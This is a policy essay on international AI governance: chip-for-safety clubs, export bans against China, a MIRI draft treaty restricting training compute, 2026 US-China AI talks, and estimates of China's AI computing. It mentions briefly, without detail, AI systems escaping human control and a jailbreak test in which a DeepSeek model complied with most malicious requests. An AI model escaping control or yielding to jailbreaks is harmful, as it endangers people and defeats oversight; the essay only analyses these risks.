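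The government then passes a law that creates the three licences. It has too few experts to enforce the law, so it asks the International AI Organization to monitor the company and the data centre on its behalf. It keeps the power to fine them or shut them down. Using outside inspectors saves the government the cost of building a technical agency and protecting the data that agency would hold. Foreign governments may also trust outside inspectors more than the government's own. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared his agency's work to a lift inspection, which would be less credible if the building's owner did it.

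Next, the government has to adopt the club's trade restrictions. Suppose the data centre earns a third of its income by renting chips to developers in an uncertified neighbour. It would have to give up those customers, which might hurt more than any of the safety rules. When the auditors return, they check that the new law works in practice, for example by asking whether the operator has ever turned away an unlicensed developer. The country passes and gets its certificate.

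Members now reopen their markets to its AI products. Its chip supply is less certain, because Trager and colleagues treat the certificate as necessary but not sufficient for exports. An exporting government could still refuse a licence for other reasons, such as fear of military use. A small, friendly country would probably get its chips, but China could pass the same audit and still not get any. Certification alone would therefore do little to raise r for China, the outsider that matters most.

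### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe named Chips for Peace after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on the promise and dangers of nuclear energy. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with other members, and working together to keep high-risk systems from non-members.

O'Keefe combines these commitments because each would be hard to sustain without the others. Countries that expect little from frontier AI have no reason to accept the burden of regulation unless they get something in return. But if members shared the technology without regulating it, they would also spread its dangers. And if non-members could still build the most dangerous systems, members would restrict themselves without becoming much safer. Controls on chips, cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models (the numbers that a model learns in training) are meant to stop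 non-members from building such systems.

The safety rules would be narrow. Developers would test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and the agreement would cover only models that have them. It would set clear rules on whether and how developers could release those models. O'Keefe leaves the detailed standards open, partly because researchers do not yet know how to control more advanced systems reliably.

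Benefit-sharing is the main addition to a plain exchange of chips for rules. The benefits could be cheap access to deployed models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, training for local experts, or cash. In the joining condition, these benefits lower c, the net cost of compliance. The outsider that stood to lose 23 by refusing would accept the rules if benefits worth 10 cut its cost of compliance from 30 to 20, and the five would not have to make their ban any harsher.

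But the safest benefits to give are those that members can withdraw. O'Keefe warns that a country could break the rules and keep any chips or model weights it had received. It would lose computing time in a member's data centre when it left the club. Governments that want technology of their own may find benefits of this kind less attractive.

It is also unclear how much benefit-sharing would help win over China. The states with the most to gain from frontier AI would pay, and the money would go mainly to poorer countries. China has a large AI industry, so the club would probably ask it to contribute, which would make joining more expensive for China. Benefit-sharing looks better suited to recruiting countries that might otherwise host Chinese data centres or accept technological aid from China.

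Under O'Keefe's proposal, a central organisation would inspect members, and members would review one another, to check that they followed the rules. Influential governments such as the United States would also use their own intelligence and diplomacy. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier AI hardware and software. O'Keefe does not set out a procedure for readmitting it.

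O'Keefe acknowledges that the plan has limits. No one knows whether members could monitor compliance at a price they would accept, and arms-control bodies have often been short of money. The plan also works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that sees AI as vital to its security may regulate its leading companies leniently, and it may be even less willing to restrain its own projects. O'Keefe also thinks an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the agreement unless China were a member.

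### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's proposal deals most directly with chips. It is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with the IAEA's safeguards. An International AI Agency would set similar safeguards for frontier AI. Members of the Secure Chips Agreement would then refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips, or the most advanced chipmaking equipment, to any state the agency had not found compliant. If the state later met the standard, members could reassess.

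Trager's organisation would mainly judge governments, whereas Belfield's agency would monitor companies and data centres and might eventually inspect them itself. Belfield's approach should make cheating harder to hide, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors closer to their most valuable technology. Belfield calls the difference a spectrum, since Trager's organisation could also monitor companies if a government requested it.

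The agreement would need only a small group of active members, and Belfield names the same five countries. They already cooperate on export controls because they worry about China's capabilities and value their ties with the United States. Belfield expects them to have more reasons to cooperate once they regulate frontier AI at home. They would not want a "compute haven", the equivalent of a tax haven, to attract developers avoiding the rules, and they would have little reason to sell chips to one. They would also want to keep their own access to chips, since even a country in the supply chain may depend on imports. The Netherlands, for example, makes lithography machines but buys its AI chips from abroad.

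Belfield would build the agreement in four phases:

1. Governments give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owner in a registry.
2. Suppliers document every transfer, and inspectors audit a random sample.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips, for example to confirm where they are.
4. Members withhold chips from states that do not comply with the agency's safeguards.

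The work before the last phase would also help governments enforce their existing controls, so they could start without committing to a safety club. But they could then easily stop before the last phase and use the registry, audits and security features only to enforce a stricter version of the present ban.

Belfield accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling and the development of rival chips, and might antagonise China, but replies that the existing controls already do this. That is a good reply for China, which already faces those controls, but a weaker one for countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which can import advanced chips now and might lose that access. The agreement would give them a new reason to look for other suppliers. They might also resent a system that let some countries decide who could have a powerful technology, as critics of the nuclear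 treaty do.

The five would also have to keep their lead in chips while the institutions are built, which Belfield expects to take years or decades. The IAEA did not agree on its model for inspections until 13 years after its founding. Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin with US allies and without China, so China would later have to accept standards it had not helped to write.

### What the club would cost the chip industry

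*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that companies renting out computing power verify the identity of very large customers, as banks do, and report the risky ones to the government. The United States could ultimately enforce the scheme abroad by threatening to withhold chips, but Egan and Heim think it would work best with goodwill and a shared purpose. They would begin with diplomacy and later set up an international body like the Financial Action Task Force (FATF).

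Both also contributed to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which discusses the threat more fully. It describes a "club approach" in which a country would have to oversee its compute providers to get cutting-edge chips. It compares this with banking, where a country needs to meet FATF standards to have unimpeded access to the US financial system. But it warns that the approach could significantly harm the American chip industry and weaken US technological leadership. The approach would also work only while the United States and its partners stayed ahead in chip hardware.

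The sellers' loss would depend on how outsiders respond. They would lose nothing if every country accepted the rules, and they would gain if China accepted them and could buy freely again. They would lose most if several countries that now buy chips refused. This gives the club a reason to start with modest rules, since each country that refuses will buy its chips elsewhere.

The three full proposals compare as follows.

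| | Trager and colleagues | O'Keefe | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | All states, though a smaller group could start | The US and democratic allies at the core, open to most states that accept the package | The five and other US allies at first |
| Standard | Possibly licences for frontier models, developers and large data centres | Rules against catastrophic risks, plus benefit-sharing and non-proliferation | The International AI Agency's safeguards, plus chip tracking |
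| What members withhold | Their markets for AI products and, optionally, chips | Frontier AI hardware and software | Large quantities of state-of-the-art chips, and the equipment to make them |
| Who judges compliance | International AI Organization | A central body, other members and influential governments | International AI Agency |
| How a state gets back in | It passes a new audit | No set procedure | Members reassess once it complies |

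None of these proposals obliges an exporting government to sell to a state that has met the standard. Belfield's comes closest, because a compliant state would be free to buy large quantities of chips. As a firmer promise, every government with a chokepoint might commit to issuing licences within, say, 90 days of a finding that the state complies. Without such a commitment, an outsider would have to comply fully first and then hope that all of those governments agreed to reward it.

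### Proposals and policies since 2025

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a "safety-conditioned export framework" in which chips would have built-in ways to verify how their owners used them. It argues that export controls already make access conditional and that manufacturers would support the change because it would open more markets to them. The limits built into the chip would apply even to a hostile buyer, at least if the buyer could not remove them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would likewise allow sales of chips and chipmaking tools only to members, though it asks far more of them.

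Other recent authors see the same leverage but would use it differently. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge notes that ASML's machines could be used as a weapon to cut any country off from advanced AI chips. Forethought, a research group, advises Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and European countries to exploit America's need for their help against China, mainly to avoid falling behind economically and militarily. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) sees promise in a future club of the EU, the United States and other democracies, but says a grand transatlantic agreement on AI is not feasible for now.

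The US government has also tried attaching conditions to chip exports. According to the MIT Center for International Studies, President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule gave trusted allies broader access to American technology than other countries. The Trump administration said it had rescinded that rule, then considered a replacement. According to Telecomlive's *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, officials discussed requiring countries that wanted 200,000 chips or more to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026 without giving a reason.

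Three days later the department invited American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for export. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes this as a second track alongside tighter control of advanced chips. The packages somewhat resemble O'Keefe's benefit-sharing because they give countries a reason to choose American technology, but the companies would sell them commercially. The State Department has also drafted a letter pressing 35 countries to choose between the United States and China on AI, according to The Jerusalem Post. These efforts suggest that Washington is willing to make access to its technology conditional, but the conditions have concerned investment, security and loyalty, not the regulation of frontier AI.

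## The case for withholding chips to keep a lead over China

Some of the strongest supporters of chip controls do not want to make China an offer. They expect AI to become the main source of military and economic power within a few years, and they want democracies to reach that point first, with enough of a lead to develop AI carefully. Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* makes the fullest version of their case. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, would sell the Chinese government no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. His argument is not wrong just because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and stands to gain from such a ban.

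### Why not trade chips for promises?

Amodei doubts that anyone could hold China to an agreement to slow down. He argues that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian governments would keep going, because AI is so valuable and nobody can enforce a halt. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is just as sceptical of a moratorium on dangerous capabilities. It argues that armed forces want many of those capabilities, including hacking, and that without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own.

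This argument is stronger against a halt than against modest rules. A secret training run that breaks a halt is hard to find, but anyone can see whether a company has published a safety plan, and outsiders can test a model once it is on the market.

Another objection is that the chips would strengthen a rival even if China complied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that real Chinese compliance would be worth 50 to the five, and that strengthening a rival would do them 20 in harm. They should make the offer if they think China is more than 40% likely to keep its word, and better inspections might persuade them that it is. But if the harm were 60, the offer would be a bad one even if China were certain to comply.

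Amodei's view is closer to the second case, because much of his concern is about AI that does exactly what the Chinese state wants. Governments today need people to carry out repression, and those people sometimes refuse. AI could watch a whole population and direct swarms of armed drones without their help. Each generation of AI also helps to build the next, so the leading state might gain a permanent lead. Requiring developers to test their models for biological dangers would address none of this. Trager and colleagues' scheme leaves out military AI, so a country could pass every audit and still build the drones.

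Sellers also cannot take chips back once a buyer has them. Amodei expects the critical period for building very powerful AI to fall within the next several years, while China still lags in making frontier chips in quantity. A chip sold now could therefore stay useful for much of that period.

According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026), the White House and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have drawn the opposite conclusion, arguing that dependence on American technology holds back China's own chip development. Amodei replies that China will build its own industry anyway and that sales only help it in the meantime. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also told The Jerusalem Post that the US cannot dissuade China from trying to end its reliance on American technology.

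If Amodei and Allen are right, the five countries will eventually lose their leverage whether they sell chips or not. That is a problem for a club, which has to keep its leverage unused while diplomats negotiate, whereas withholding chips uses it immediately.

### What a lead would buy

Amodei thinks withholding chips could slow autocracies by a few years at most, because after that they will make their own. Democracies could use this time to build AI more carefully and still win comfortably. Laws and industry standards would restrain the race among companies within democracies.

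Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that the US and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It estimated in May 2026 that American systems were at least several months ahead. A developer with an 18-month lead could hold a model back for six months of tests and still be a year ahead, while the same tests would use up all of a six-month lead.

The time gained from a lead could be used to fix software flaws, as Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview illustrates. In April 2026, the company gave the model, which is very good at finding such flaws, only to selected partners. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

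Supporters also expect a lead to bring bargaining power. Anthropic calls a lead a prerequisite for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states, and thinks talks with China on AI safety will go best when the US is far ahead. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, argues that the country that leads in deploying compute worldwide will have leverage over the rules for using it.

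CNAS would keep frontier training in the US and its closest allies and deny China any compute that offers a meaningful military or strategic advantage. But it would supply less powerful computing to partners around the world, and names India and Brazil among the countries to court. It warns that relying too much on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains.

Chips may be of little use in those later negotiations. If China can make its own within several years, as Amodei expects, an offer to resume sales will be worth much less by the time the US has secured its lead. Washington would then need to offer something else, such as access to American models.

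In Congress, the case for withholding chips is mainly military. Representative Brian Mast, who sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, argued that AI is an unusual race in which "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026). He modelled the bill on the way Congress reviews arms sales. He compared selling China advanced chips to selling it a fighter jet or a tank (The Ripon Society, *Saying America is in an AI Arms Race, Mast Leads Effort*, 2026).

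The Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban exports of the most capable chips to adversaries, require officials to give Congress 30 days' notice before licensing other advanced chips, and speed up exports to allies (FDD Action, *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). Congress may soon pass a version of the act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leaders of both chambers agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

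The MATCH Act applies the same thinking to chipmaking machines. *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from Senator Andy Kim's office, says the act is meant to keep adversaries from buying chokepoint tools they cannot build themselves.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei proposes a coalition similar to O'Keefe's Chips for Peace. Members would share chips and chipmaking tools freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, spread the benefits of AI and defend one another against hostile AI.

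Under the safety rules Amodei suggests, independent testers would examine every model above a certain level of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Governments could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

Amodei wants membership in the coalition to be as attractive as possible and the disadvantages of staying out to be clear, which is close to Nordhaus's reasoning. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit other countries that met its standards, so an undecided country could join by meeting them. Ideally the whole world would join.

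The Chinese government, by contrast, would have to give up much of its surveillance state to join, because members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. That probably raises c, the cost of complying in the joining condition, far above the value of access to chips. Amodei's January essay also opposes selling chips to the Chinese Communist Party whatever safety rules it adopts, which amounts to setting r, the chance that compliance restores access, to zero.

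The ban therefore cannot change China's behaviour by promising access to chips, but it can still limit what China builds. Members of a club would prefer not to carry out their threat to withhold chips, whereas supporters of denial want China to go without them. Exporters' losses also last longer under the ban, because they cannot regain their Chinese customers even if China complies with safety rules.

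Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, not only to friendly countries, and that states are more likely to follow rules they helped write. Ryan points out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was for rivals as well as friends, but concedes that inspection can be very hard to agree on. Talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, after a decade, when the US rejected the draft. Ryan concludes that governments should start designing AI inspections early, though a supporter of withholding chips could just as easily conclude that governments should not count on having inspections in time.

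### Treating chips like enriched uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues also want strict controls on chips, but mainly to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states, which could use AI to engineer pathogens or attack infrastructure. They would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, which governments track closely because missing uranium endangers all of them, even rivals.

Their tracking system would resemble Belfield's registry and audits. Buyers with a good record might not need an export licence, but they would have to report every resale or move. Cameras that reveal tampering would help inspectors confirm that the chips were still in the data centre. Officials would also check that owners had taken obsolete chips out of use.

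New firmware, the software built into a chip, could add a location check. The chip would measure how long signals took to reach it from several known places, which would locate it to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. That is usually precise enough to identify the country, and the chip could shut itself down if it were in a country where it isn't allowed.

This plan treats China as a possible partner. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the US helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical weapons materials through the Nunn–Lugar programme, because both countries would have been in danger if others had obtained them. Hendrycks and colleagues think China might guard its AI chips for the same reason. The plan does not need to offer China chips in return, as a club would, but it covers only dangers that both governments want to prevent.

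Hendrycks and colleagues are much more worried than Amodei about what a large lead would provoke. A state that fell far behind would fear that the leader would dominate it, or lose control of its AI and cause a catastrophe. They expect the lagging state to sabotage the leader's project, perhaps by hacking or, in an extreme case, by attacking data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, a 24-month lead could be more dangerous than a narrow one.

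They also doubt that AI companies can protect their models from a superpower's spies without crippling their own work, so theft might shrink any lead.

The two kinds of control overlap in practice. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the campaign arm of the organisation that Hendrycks directs, supports a chip security bill partly on the grounds that China cannot compete without American chips.

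### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Withholding chips can reduce risk without China's cooperation, so supporters have a good answer to the complaint that it gives China no reason to behave better. With fewer chips, Chinese developers would build dangerous systems later, and they currently take fewer precautions than American developers. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In US government tests using a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese labs also often let anyone download their models, and users can then remove the safeguards. If a ban delayed such a model by a year, the rest of the world would have another year to prepare.

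But withholding chips offers no such protection against American mistakes. An AI system that escaped control in California would endanger members and non-members alike. Withholding chips makes that less likely only if those in the lead use the extra time to be careful.

Withholding chips may not make AI development safer, especially if the resulting lead is small. Anthropic itself warns that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent tests, and governments would hesitate to regulate. That is a reason to want a large lead, but controls that produced only a narrow one could make matters worse, because both governments would see themselves as racing for supremacy and feel unable to slow down.

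Hendrycks and colleagues think officials in that position might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere.

Even a country with a large lead might not use it to take more time over safety. Mast argues that being ahead helps a country get further ahead. Amodei made a similar point in January 2025, when he wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", as quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*. If they are right, each month of delay for safety shortens the lead by more than a month, because a developer that holds back its next model for safety tests also delays the help that model would give in building its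 successor. Amodei acknowledges a "genuine tension" between taking time over safety and staying ahead of authoritarian states.

American companies also race one another, and a lead over China would not stop them. The first company to pause for tests could lose customers to an American rival. Amodei proposes regulation that binds them all, but he wrote in January 2026 that US policymakers had largely rejected even modest proposals. A club would make such regulation a condition of membership. The chip bills in Congress would impose the ban whether or not the US regulated its own developers, so the bills alone might extend the US lead without any company using the time for tests.

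Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, argues that an alliance racing ahead of China would go against America's own security interests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks such an adversarial approach makes a good outcome less likely. These two views are compatible, since the US could keep its export ban and still tell Beijing under what conditions it would lift the ban.

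## The case for making China a founder of the agreement

A threat to withhold chips may coerce a small country but fail against China, which trains its own frontier models and makes some of its own chips. If so, the five should agree on the rules with China before using their leverage on everyone else. This practical argument does not depend on whether excluding China would be fair.

### Why exclusion might fail

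An export ban affects only the chips that China would import. If China could make 60% of the chips it needs, a ban that nobody evaded would stop the other 40% but would not limit how Chinese developers used the 60%. Under an agreement that China had signed, inspectors could visit its factories and data centres, so the agreement could cover both domestic and imported chips.

Bans may also speed up Chinese chip production. Asia Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese commentators broadly expect tighter controls to push the country's firms towards self-sufficiency. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent partly agreed. He said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips as it tried to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

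Dangers that arose outside the club would also reach its members. In a Toda Peace Institute critique of Amodei's coalition, Ryan points out that a pathogen designed with AI or an AI system that escaped human control would threaten people whichever side their government was on. Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification before the next big advance in AI. A body broader than any one coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

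Ryan is right about the dangers, but they alone do not show that exclusion fails. A ban could still delay a dangerous Chinese model, though members would need a way to deal with the model when it arrived.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in mid-2025, argues that no guardrails can work globally without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. It notes that DeepSeek built advanced models despite US export controls. It also argues that American policy has blocked an international safety regime and will continue to block one. That last claim now looks too strong, because Washington and Beijing opened talks on AI in 2026 with the controls still in place, though the talks have not produced anything like a safety regime.

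The best argument for including China is probably that the US could offer it something besides chips, namely limits on American AI. Let b be the value to China of American limits that would apply only if China accepted the same ones, allowing for the chance that Washington breaks its word. The joining condition becomes

r · q · (1 − s) · (1 − e) · V + b > c

In the earlier example, an outsider that made 60% of its own chips refused the rules because it expected to lose 23 by refusing and 30 by complying. If it valued American restraint at 10, its net loss from complying would fall to 20, and it would accept. Building more factories would make China less vulnerable to a chip ban, but would not reduce the value of this offer.

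The US would have to accept the deal too, and it would give up more than China if it were ahead.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes in detail how such a deal might work. Its four authors, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to stop everyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades.

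The US and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². GPT-4 used about twenty times the upper limit and DeepSeek's R1 about four times, so companies in both countries would have to stop training frontier models but could keep running the ones they had.

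Within 120 days, countries would also have to move every cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, into declared data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Article VI of the draft sets the rules for selling chips and the tools to make them.

| What is for sale | To a party to the treaty | To a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumed approved, with tracking | Presumed denied |
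| Tools for making AI chips | Only if the whole Executive Council agrees | Presumed denied |
| Other advanced chips and tools | No restriction | Only with authorisation |

Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory, through packaging and assembly, to a declared data centre. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap the world's annual output, so that no country could build up enough capacity to leave the treaty and race ahead.

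One proposed precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile plants. Inspectors could weigh large vehicles leaving a plant and sometimes x-ray them. Chips are harder to check because inspectors cannot easily tell from the outside what a chip can do.

The draft restricts tools more tightly than chips so that a country cannot join, import the machines and then withdraw.

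This rule would give China a veto over much of the five's trade. The Netherlands would need China's consent to ship ASML's machines for making AI chips to TSMC or Samsung, just as China would need US consent to buy them. The treaty would also restrict research into better AI chips and better ways of making them, which is central to ASML's and TSMC's work.

The council could admit other states with leverage over AI, but the draft does not guarantee the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan or South Korea a seat. They would have to help enforce a treaty that limited their most valuable companies and that two other governments controlled. Taiwan's position would be especially awkward, because Beijing does not recognise it as a state. It might have to join in another capacity, as it did when it entered the World Trade Organization as a customs territory.

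### How the five would enforce it on other states

According to a late 2025 estimate, if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The five could make catching up much harder by refusing to supply chips and tools to states outside the treaty.

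If China were a founder, states outside the agreement would also have no alternative supplier of advanced AI chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that if the US, China and their close allies took part, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to produce state-of-the-art AI chips. The climate models also support making China a founder, since a club in those models could demand a much higher carbon price when China was among its founders.

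Member states could use the coalition's computing power for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with the cost. States that stayed out would lose access to chips and might be unable to sell their AI services to members. They could still rent chips in a member's data centre, where inspectors would check how the chips were used, though the draft notes that members could ban this too.

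If a country built an unauthorised AI project with its own chips, members could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable the hardware. The draft therefore presents the right to make and hold chips without facing this response as a reason to join.

In the joining condition, s is the share of chips that an outsider can replace. A higher s would no longer protect the outsider so well, because members would also act against the chips it made itself. That threat is believable against a small country, but against China it could lead to war between nuclear powers, which is a strong reason to want China's agreement first.

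The MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how governments have dealt with states that sought nuclear weapons. North Korea's case is discouraging because it built the weapons despite severe sanctions. The team thinks a single unaligned superintelligence could be worse than a nuclear war, so even one such failure would be unacceptable.

Hidden data centres are another weakness. The authors think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the upper limit on training. At the same efficiency, 1,000 would reach it in about 12 days and could match GPT-4's training run in about eight months. The treaty would also rely on whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and short-notice inspections to find such sites.

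The treaty's proponents accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. They propose working toward it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. At the first meeting, in Beijing, they agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that they signed nothing on guardrails, and that by September the chips Washington had licensed for China were still not reaching the country.

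Trade negotiators took charge of the AI dialogue, and Fudan University expected this to shift it towards export controls and the governance of models. The first session took place during trade talks in the US in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Having the same officials handle trade and AI might make it easier to exchange chips for safety rules, but it could also let either side use safety as leverage in a tariff dispute.

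Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not cover who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

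The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions.

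Sharing test methods and reporting incidents would fit the first stage of MIRI's plan. But these steps do not limit what either country can train, and the US tightened its chip controls again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the dialogue's relationship to those controls as an issue the two sides still need to address. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

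### Would China negotiate without the pressure?

Supporters of pressure reply that China is talking only because the controls hurt. They argue that Beijing would have little reason to accept limits if it could buy all the chips it wanted, and that offering it a founder's seat now would give up leverage. The Cairo Review quotes their aim, which is to isolate adversaries until they are "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world".

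The order of events is consistent with this. The US imposed its main controls in October 2022, and the two governments held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 and again in 2026. But AI also became far more capable over those years, which could have led both governments to talk even without the controls. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators say Washington asked for the 2026 talks because it feared China was getting ahead.

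China has ordered few of the H200 chips already on offer, which is some evidence that it is not negotiating to get chips. It might, however, be holding out for better ones.

A shortage of chips could also make China want to verify that the US is slowing its AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the US has about 80% of the world's AI chips and builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war because it fears that the US will use the system to develop superintelligence. The two countries then sign an agreement that mainly lets China verify the slowdown, and perhaps gives it some of the economic benefits.

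The scenario is invented, but it points to a problem with using pressure to get an agreement. The further China falls behind, the more it gains from limits on both countries, and the more the US gives up by accepting them. Pressure could therefore make China more willing to sign and the US less willing. When Trump resisted guardrails in September, his stated reason was that he wanted to keep America's lead, which fits this pattern.

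China's response to changes in US controls would be better evidence of whether pressure works than the fact that it is talking. If pressure works, China should make concessions after the US tightens controls and stop making them when the US relaxes controls. If pressure drives China away, tighter controls should end the talks. Xi still met Trump three days after the November controls and agreed to draw up an action plan for relations, as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) describes. This is weak evidence, because cancelling a summit at short notice is difficult and agreeing to write a plan commits China to little.

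The US could learn more by making two offers. It could first propose that each country let the other's inspectors into a few large data centres, with no change to the chip controls. If Beijing agreed, that would suggest it values American restraint for its own sake, although the controls might still have made it more willing. If it refused, Washington could repeat the proposal and offer a specified number of chips as well. If Beijing then accepted, that would support the case for trading chips for safety rules, while a second refusal would strengthen the case for withholding chips.

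## How much computing the five could cut off, and how fast China can replace it

In the joining condition, the pressure on China depends partly on V, how much the five's chips and tools are worth to China, and on s, the share of that value China could replace. Nobody can observe either number, but researchers have counted the chips China has and estimated how many it can make, and their figures put rough limits on s.

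### Where China's computing comes from

Analysts add up different AI chips in H100-equivalents, dividing the number of 8-bit operations each chip can do per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100. A chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half an H100-equivalent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

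| Origin | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Sold by Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |

The first two rows rest mainly on sales data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, and on Chinese companies' reports of their own shipments. Huawei accounts for about three-quarters of the Chinese chips. The other two rows come largely from simulations, which drew many random values from plausible ranges and added up the results. A second ChinaTalk estimate, which was worked backwards from the computing that Chinese models would need for training and everyday use, came to nearly the same total. The agreement is mildly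 reassuring, but with ranges this wide it could easily be luck.

The figure for smuggled chips may be too low. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them, more than twice ChinaTalk's median.

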